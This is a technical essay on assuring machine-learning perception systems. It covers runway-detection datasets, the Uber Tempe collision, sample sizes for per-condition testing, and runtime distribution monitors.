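Later work explained most of the ImageNet drop. The drop had persisted even after researchers controlled for selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture shows a given class, which measures how clear the picture is. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for a statistical bias in the comparison. This left only about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

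Noise in the measurements can create such a bias. Suppose 60% of all workers would accept a picture, but only ten of them see it. There is about a one in six chance that at least eight of the ten will accept it, making it look much clearer than it is. If the pool contains many such pictures, researchers who select pictures with a measured frequency of 80% or more will get a set that is harder than the measured frequencies indicate.

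The classifiers date from 2019 or earlier, so the size of the drop describes older models. The same mechanism would apply to a runway dataset. Two teams could follow the same collection plan but discard "unclear" images by slightly different standards, and the same detector could then get noticeably different scores on their datasets, even though every image is inside the domain.

### Simulated pictures of permitted approaches

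Simulators make it easy to satisfy a list of conditions, because developers can generate any combination of distance, angle and light. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the harm from unrealistic images depends on whether developers use them for training or testing. In training, they may keep the model from learning the right features. In testing, they make the estimate of field performance wrong, and the error goes unnoticed unless someone also examines the model's behaviour under the target conditions.

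The X-Plane detector's poor results on other tools' pictures showed that the tools also differ from one another. Bougacha and colleagues found a closer match between ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which both drape flat satellite photographs over the terrain. A detector trained on either did reasonably well on the other. Google Earth Studio, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite imagery, gave the best results of any single source.

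Even the listed conditions varied slightly between tools. The tools can place the same runway a few metres apart, so an aircraft near the edge of the landing cone can be inside it in one tool and outside it in another. Whether every image is inside the cone therefore depends slightly on the tool used. Bougacha and colleagues had to locate the runway corners separately for each tool and allow a tolerance at the edges.

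None of those tests used real photographs, so they show that simulated sources differ from one another but not how any of them compares with real images. Chigot and colleagues' detector trained only on simulated images scored 59.0 on real day photographs, about the same as the detector trained on real ones. A poor result on other simulators' pictures evidently doesn't have to mean a poor result on real photographs, although the two teams used different detectors and data.

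The simulated set had ten times as many images and airports as the real one, so the tie does not show that a simulated image is as good as a real one. The real photographs also included many similar views of the same runways, and their automatic labels may contain errors. Chigot and colleagues suggest that the earlier training on COCO helped too, because it exposed the network to real photographs before any simulated ones.

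The mixtures say more about what simulation leaves out. Adding the 1,000 real photographs to the 10,000 simulated pictures raised the day score from 59.0 to 65.3, even though the dataset grew by only a tenth and gained no new airports. The photographs probably contained something about real cameras or real approaches that the simulator had missed. (They may also have shown the runways from different positions, so the gain need not all come from realism.)

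The detector's gain from the same real day photographs barely carried over to real night scenes. When the simulated pictures included night scenes, adding those photographs raised the day score by 9.2 points and the night score by 0.2.

A developer with that dataset could truthfully tick "night" on a checklist, since it contained 5,000 night images from 199 airports. Yet the detector trained only on simulated images scored 43.2 at night, 14 points below its day score. Runways may be harder to detect at night, or simulated night images may resemble real ones less closely than simulated day images do. A detector trained on real night photographs would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

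It is also unclear how much the simulated night images contributed. The night score rose from 15.2 with the real-only detector to 43.2, but some of that improvement could come from the larger number of images and airports. The paper does not report how the detector trained only on simulated daylight scored on the night photographs, which would have settled this. Simulated night images seem well worth having, but the results do not justify substituting them for tests on real ones.

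### Looking for the conditions a model can handle

Ryan and McDermid think the problem is more fundamental than a few missing parameters. People describe a domain by what they notice, such as weather and road layout, whereas a neural network processes arrays of numbers. Tightening the description, widening the tests and collecting more data will fill some of the gaps between the two, but the cost may be disproportionate to the benefit, and engineers may be left with "a false sense of confidence".

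In their example, YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled street art on a building as a bus. A list of road conditions is unlikely to include murals. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain must be hard for a model because it is hard for people. The experiment with damaged runway images supports this warning, since heavy sensor noise caused far more errors than heavy fog.

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers still begin with a human description and use it to design and train the model. The engineers would then "interrogate" the trained model, probing it to find out where it works, and compare the result with the description. Where the two differ, safety engineers would first ask whether another part of the system could cover the gap. They would retrain the model only if the gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy. Engineers would also build monitors for the known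 gaps and decide how long or how often the system could tolerate being in one.

One could reply that knowing a model's scope isn't enough to decide whether anyone may use it. A detector might perfectly identify a runway that is closed for repairs. Whether an aircraft may land in fog depends on the crew, the other equipment, the airport and the law, and engineers can't assess any of these by testing the detector. The scope also doesn't determine what the job requires. If a car's detector fails on people who cross between junctions, people will still cross there after engineers write "no pedestrians outside crosswalks" into its domain.

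This objection seems right, but it applies only to a stronger proposal than Ryan and McDermid's. They keep the human description as the starting point and use the interrogation to find hazards in it. Knowing where the model fails can be a reason to withhold permission or add a safeguard, even though knowing where it succeeds is never enough to grant it.

The more serious objection is that the approach may not be feasible, and the paper itself acknowledges this uncertainty. Engineers would have to translate a model's internal values into terms that a safety analysis can use, such as roads and weather. The model's actual domain may vary over time and with its inputs, and retraining could change it enough to force a redesign of the surrounding system. The short paper proposes a research direction but reports no experiments.

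Even the model-scope check missed most of the detector's errors in the runway results, which suggests that much work remains. Also, if the people doing the interrogation vary only the parameters they thought to list, they will miss whatever the list left out.

### The Tempe collision

Ryan and McDermid cite a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, as a consequence of a model's failure to understand its intended domain. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

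Uber had restricted its tests in Tempe to certain conditions, and the car was within all of them.

| Declared limit | Situation at the time |
|---|---|
| Designated routes that the company had already mapped | The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop |
| At most 45 mph | It approached at just under 45 mph and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |
| Urban and rural roads, excluding highways | A city road with a 45 mph speed limit |
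| No heavy rain or snow | No rain or snow |
| Dry or wet roads, without accumulated snow | The road was dry |
| No restriction on lighting | Night, with street lighting |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, the permitted conditions expressly included daytime, nighttime and twilight, so the lighting entry is not just an oversight in the list.

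The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle", back to "other" and again to "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

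The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The design relied on the human operator to take over during the delay, but she was looking down at her phone, where she was streaming a television show. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit, and the design did not allow full braking just to make an impact less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

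The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. Neither the findings nor the statement of probable cause mentions training data, so they do not show whether Uber had too few images of people pushing bicycles at night or had plenty and the classifier still failed.

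Some of the failure clearly came from design choices rather than data. The system was designed to discard an object's history after each reclassification and to delay braking. Better training data might have made the classification steadier, but both rules would have remained. Ryan and McDermid therefore go further than the investigation does when they interpret the collision as a mismatch between a human domain and a model's.

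The collision is better evidence of a gap in the list of conditions. The declared limits covered speed, roads, weather and light but did not mention people crossing away from crosswalks, although such people greatly affected the software. Uber could have found this gap, because its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they met jaywalking pedestrians, and operator training covered such encounters.

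The limits also didn't specify how common each kind of road user was. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side of the road. When the city counted pedestrians near the crash site for 24 hours that June, it recorded 66, and a nearby concert had probably raised that number. The term "urban roads" covers both cars and pedestrians but doesn't indicate that cars were hundreds of times more common there.

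In Uber's later simulation of the same encounter, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian from about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Uber ran the test itself, and because the software had changed in several ways, the result cannot show which change mattered. But the road, the darkness and the pedestrian's movements were the same, and every declared condition held in both cases.

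Before Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it changed its software to include jaywalking as a possible goal in its predictions and to stop discarding an object's earlier positions. It also narrowed the domain to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph. The lower speed gives a car more time to stop, but people can still step into the road anywhere on the loop.

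## What an assurance argument needs in order to connect the two

Uber's car was within every declared limit in Tempe, but those limits gave no reason to expect its software to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. Developers have to support a chain of claims that links the listed conditions to a justified claim about performance, and a failure in any of them can make the argument fail.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
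|---|---|---|
| The domain lists the conditions that matter | Expert review, hazard analysis, records of past operation, tests of properties left off the list | Nobody thought of a condition that affects the model, such as snow beside the runway |
| The data requirements follow from the domain | A record tracing each requirement on the images to an operating condition | A condition has no counterpart in the images, or the requirements only describe what the data tool can produce |
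| The dataset meets the requirements | Counts for each condition cell, comparisons of proportions, label checks | The records omit a condition, or the images are unrealistic |
| The model performs well enough in every cell | Independent tests in each cell, judged against a limit derived from the safety target | Testers use too few cases, or too many similar ones |
| The operational frequencies are known, if the safety target is an average | Timetables, weather records, traffic counts | The operator changes its routes or hours |
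| The system detects departures from both the domain and the training distribution | Measured detection and false-alarm rates | The checks miss departures, or reject so much that the system is rarely available |

EASA's objectives and AMLAS ask for much of this evidence but leave the number of tests to the developer.

### From a landing cone to requirements on images

Cappi and colleagues worked through the early steps for the runway detector. They began with the condition that the system must permit a landing whenever the aircraft is inside the landing cone, then narrowed it to suit the detector. For example, a detector can't determine which of two parallel runways the crew wants, so they allowed only positions inside the cone of a single runway. Restrictions like this have to go back to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who may accept them or change the design.

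The requirement for clear daylight was added because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. The data tool's limits therefore restricted the landings, which reverses the intended order of the argument. The restriction is at least written down, where a reviewer can see it. Adding Microsoft Flight Simulator to the image generator later made the restriction unnecessary.

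At this stage, their best description of the permitted images was every image a camera could capture during a landing on any of an extremely large number of runways. Nobody can check a dataset against that description, so they looked for properties that people can measure or recognise in an image.

Geometry provides some of the links between the operational domain and the training images. One matrix converts the positions of the runway's corners into coordinates centred on the camera, and another projects those onto the image. In the simplest case, an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans about $fw/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f = 2{,}000$, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 16 pixels at 3 nautical miles and 90 pixels at 1 kilometre, so the dataset needs runways across this range of sizes. A lens with a different focal length would change the sizes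 even if the landing cone stayed the same.

Working through the geometry can also reveal conflicts between conditions. Cappi and colleagues measure distance to an aiming point 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, and the cone extends to about 150 metres from that point. At that distance the aircraft has already crossed the start of the runway, so an image taken there cannot meet another condition, which requires the whole runway to be visible. A completeness check that required images from every part of the cone would therefore require some that the domain excludes.

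For properties that geometry does not cover, Cappi and colleagues sort what people see in the image by its importance for recognising a runway:

- Primary concepts are essential, such as the four-sided shape, the clear edge and the main markings.
- Secondary concepts help, but the detector must work without them. They include the control tower and tyre marks.
- Tertiary concepts should make no difference, such as seasonal colours, nearby buildings and mountains.
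- Quaternary concepts show that the object is something else, such as cars on a motorway.

The lists can depend on distance, because markings that are clear at a few hundred metres may be invisible at several kilometres.

Classing seasonal colour as tertiary would justify leaving snow off the list of conditions only if the trained detector ignores seasonal colour. Cappi and colleagues suggest using explanation methods to find out which concepts a model relies on, and changing the training data or retraining the model if it relies on a tertiary one. Developers could use these methods to test a decision to leave a condition out, although the paper does not try this.

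### Checking the dataset against the requirements

The resulting data requirements cover suitable image sources, completeness, representativeness and accurate labels. The evidence that LARD meets them is uneven. The labels on its synthetic images are precise because the image generator calculates where the runway corners fall in each one. But Cappi and colleagues leave the justification for using synthetic images to future work, so they have not yet shown that the image sources are suitable.

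To assess completeness, they plotted the aircraft positions and found that the training images spanned the whole cone. Such a plot can rule out large gaps, but it doesn't show that all the images are inside the cone, and Dario and colleagues later found that more than a third were outside it. In the newer runway dataset, Bougacha and colleagues label each runway as inside the domain or just outside it, which makes this easy to check.

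To assess representativeness, Cappi and colleagues assumed that their test set faithfully represented the permitted images, then compared the training set with it. The two sets had similar runway positions and rectangle shapes, but the same tool had produced the synthetic images in both. The real photographs in the test set differed slightly, with runways shifted towards the bottom right, apparently because of the cameras' positions in the cockpits.

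A written target distribution would allow a better comparison. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that compared the durations of flight phases with target distributions written into the ODD. That work tested only one simple feature, and according to the paper, how to do the same across many parameters is an open question.

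Completeness is easier to measure. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the domain of a collision-avoidance system into 192,000 cells. Removing cells in which a conflict could not occur or the aircraft were moving apart vertically leaves 76,416. The 1.97 million data records covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%, because the original scenarios were not designed for coverage. The method lists the empty cells so that developers can create scenarios for them.

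One record is enough to cover a cell, so coverage shows that somebody tried the condition but not that the model handled it correctly. Removing diverging aircraft also seems risky, because a wrong instruction from the system could turn one back towards the other.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

Developers need a limit before they can say a model performs well enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. A network processes each camera image to detect the sign, and a simple rule confirms it if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images.

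Pilots are still responsible for spotting signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, with an allowance of one per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis divided this allowance among the parts of the system. On that basis, Pai allows the network and its confirmation rule to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the system misses the sign with probability

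$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the limit of 0.0002 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai requires $p$ to be no more than 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.00005. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could therefore be part of a system that misses only one sign in 20,000.

Pai then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how large the test dataset must be. The chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true rate by more than 0.012 (half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1) must be at most 0.1%. This requires 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution.

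The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose 1% of signs are so worn that the network misses them in 80% of images, and it misses the rest in about 9.3%. The average is still 10%, so the network meets the requirement. But the system will fail to confirm about 98% of the worn signs, so it will miss nearly 1% of all signs, about 49 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that images from one video are not independent. Pai assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says that testers must verify them on realistic, dependent data. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction, but the image-level requirement does so only if misses are independent. Testers therefore have to check the limit for whole taxi operations as well. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the current requirements too optimistic.

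Pai sets two separate requirements for inputs. They must be in-domain, meaning they belong to the defined input space, and in-distribution, meaning they are consistent with the function the model is intended to perform. The system's design has to ensure both. Because the average miss rate also depends on how often different inputs occur, Pai ties the limit to a period in which the input distribution is expected to stay stable.

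### How many tests each cell needs

Suppose the safety analysis allows an error rate of 0.1%, and testers run $n$ independent tests in one condition cell without an error. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

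Showing that the error rate in one cell is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests without an error. Showing that a system meets Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 would take about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a miss.

For 20 cells, 3,000 tests each would not support a 95% claim about all of them together. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the cells are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Testers can fix this by allowing each bound only a twentieth of that 5% chance, or 0.25%. Since $\ln(1/0.0025)$ is about 6, each cell then needs about 6,000 tests, for a total of about 120,000.

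This correction is easy to overlook. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a sample size for testing each cell of a driving domain and states that the results will be accurate in every cell with probability at least $1-\delta$. But the formula, $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$, provides that confidence only for each cell taken individually. Covering all 20 cells at once requires replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/20$. With a margin $\varepsilon$ of 5 percentage points and $\delta$ of 5%, this raises the number of tests per cell from 738 to 1,337.

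A model is likely to pass all 120,000 tests without an error only if its true error rate is far below the limit. Even with a true error rate of one in a million, it would fail the whole set about one time in nine. Testers can allow for a few errors by planning more tests. If they accept one error in a cell, that cell needs about 8,200 tests. They have to fix the number of tests and allowed errors beforehand, because adding tests after each error until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the stated confidence.

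Most current runway detectors could not meet a 0.1% error limit on single images. The one that Dario and colleagues tested was wrong on 20% of them. The limit is more realistic for a system that combines many images, as Pai's does, and each test would then be a whole landing approach.

If the bound holds in every cell, it also holds for every mix of cells. The passenger airline and the cargo operator could both rely on the same 120,000 tests, without reweighting the results or knowing how often they will land at night. Bounding the average error for one operator would take 3,000 error-free tests in operational proportions, so covering every mix takes 40 times as many. The number of tests also rises quickly with the number of cells. Applying the same limit to all 76,416 cells in the collision-avoidance example would take more than a billion tests.

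### What can still vary within a cell

The bound for a cell assumes that its test images resemble the images the system will receive in that cell. If all 6,000 test images for the night cell come from airports in well-lit cities, they provide no bound for airports in unlit countryside. The developers no longer need to know the proportion of night landings, but they still need a representative sample of night images.

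Smaller cells leave less room for such differences. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) divide a domain into "micro-ODDs" and demonstrate the idea with a shunting locomotive that has to stop for obstacles. They replace real obstacles with cubes of different sizes and record whether the locomotive stops safely or crashes. Using cubes keeps the number of cases manageable, but a cube may be easier or harder to detect than a person of the same size, so the results depend on that simplification.

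The tests also have to be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. Suppose the 6,000 images in a cell come from 30 landings, with 200 frames from each. If the detector either succeeds or fails on all the frames of a landing, the testers have only 30 independent results. At the confidence needed for 20 cells, 30 successes give an upper bound of about 18% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% for 6,000 independent successes.

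Dario and colleagues divided their data by runway because images of one runway can be too similar even when they come from different flights. Their 2,212 test images showed only 79 runways. Even if the detector had found all 79, and they were a random sample of the runways in service, it could still fail completely on up to 3.7% of runways, at 95% confidence.

Statisticians have methods for dependent tests, such as the conservative Bayesian approach in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Assessors state a few beliefs they already hold, such as how confident they are that the software meets an engineering goal. The method then finds the most pessimistic starting assumptions consistent with those beliefs and calculates how much confidence the tests justify. Assessors still have to defend their initial beliefs, and collecting images from more landings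 and runways seems a better first step.

### When the safety target is an average

If some cells never meet the limit, or are too rare to test thousands of times, developers can argue from average performance instead, but they need to know how often each cell occurs in operation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) distinguishes directed tests, which are used to find faults, from operational tests, which measure reliability on cases drawn in the proportions expected in use. Engineers call those proportions the operational profile, which here means the operational distribution.

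Whether a system can be shown to meet its target can depend heavily on how often a rare condition occurs. Suppose tests bound the error rate at 0.05% by day and 2% at night, and the target is an average of 0.1%. If 2% of landings are at night, the bound on the average is 0.089%, which meets the target, but if 3% are, it is about 0.109%, which does not. The developers would have to know the share of night landings to within about half a percentage point and update that figure whenever the timetable changed.

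Frequencies can also depend on one another. Cappi and colleagues point out that the distribution of weather differs between Toulouse and Montreal. An airline that adds flights to Montreal therefore changes its mix of weather as well as its mix of airports.

Tests drawn in operational proportions can allow some errors. Using Wiesbrock's formula, if the true failure rate is about half the limit $p_0$, the number of tests needed is roughly

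$$n \approx \frac{2z^2}{p_0}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. For a limit of 0.1%, that is about 7,700 tests, with about four failures expected. The formula is an approximation that works less well when so few failures occur, so it is better for planning than for the final claim.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines the operational profile with tests of how a classifier responds to small changes to an input, in order to estimate the probability that the classifier will misclassify a random input in operation. Its argument starts with safety targets for the whole system and works down to the learned component, as Pai's does. These robustness tests add evidence that ordinary accuracy tests lack, because they cover the area around each input as well as the input itself.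 The estimate still depends on having the right operational profile.

### Checking conditions and data in use

Evidence from development applies only while the system stays within its domain and its inputs resemble the test data, so the system has to check both during operation. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify rule-based checks of the domain's written limits. These checks help only if the pilot or another system can take over when the aircraft exceeds a limit.

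Checks on single inputs can detect unfamiliar images, but not a change in how often familiar ones occur. Every night landing by the cargo operator could pass both a domain check and a distribution check. The operator would need a log of many landings to see that 60% were at night, compared with 5% in the test data. If the assurance argument uses an average, the operator needs to monitor the mix of day and night landings over weeks or months.

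SafeML measures the statistical distance between a batch of recent inputs and a sample of the training data, and triggers a fallback if the distance exceeds a threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues calculated that their driving simulation needed 91 inputs per batch and raised this to 120, or four seconds of video. They set the initial threshold from the distance between the training data and inputs the model had misclassified. The balance between correct and false alarms was much worse when the simulated driver sped and ignored traffic signs than when it drove moderately.

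Their test also compared only batches in which every prediction was wrong with batches at 80% accuracy, so it does not show how well SafeML detects a gradual decline. Four seconds may also be too long for some uses. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second covers 280 metres in that time, and nearly all of the 120 frames would show the same runway.
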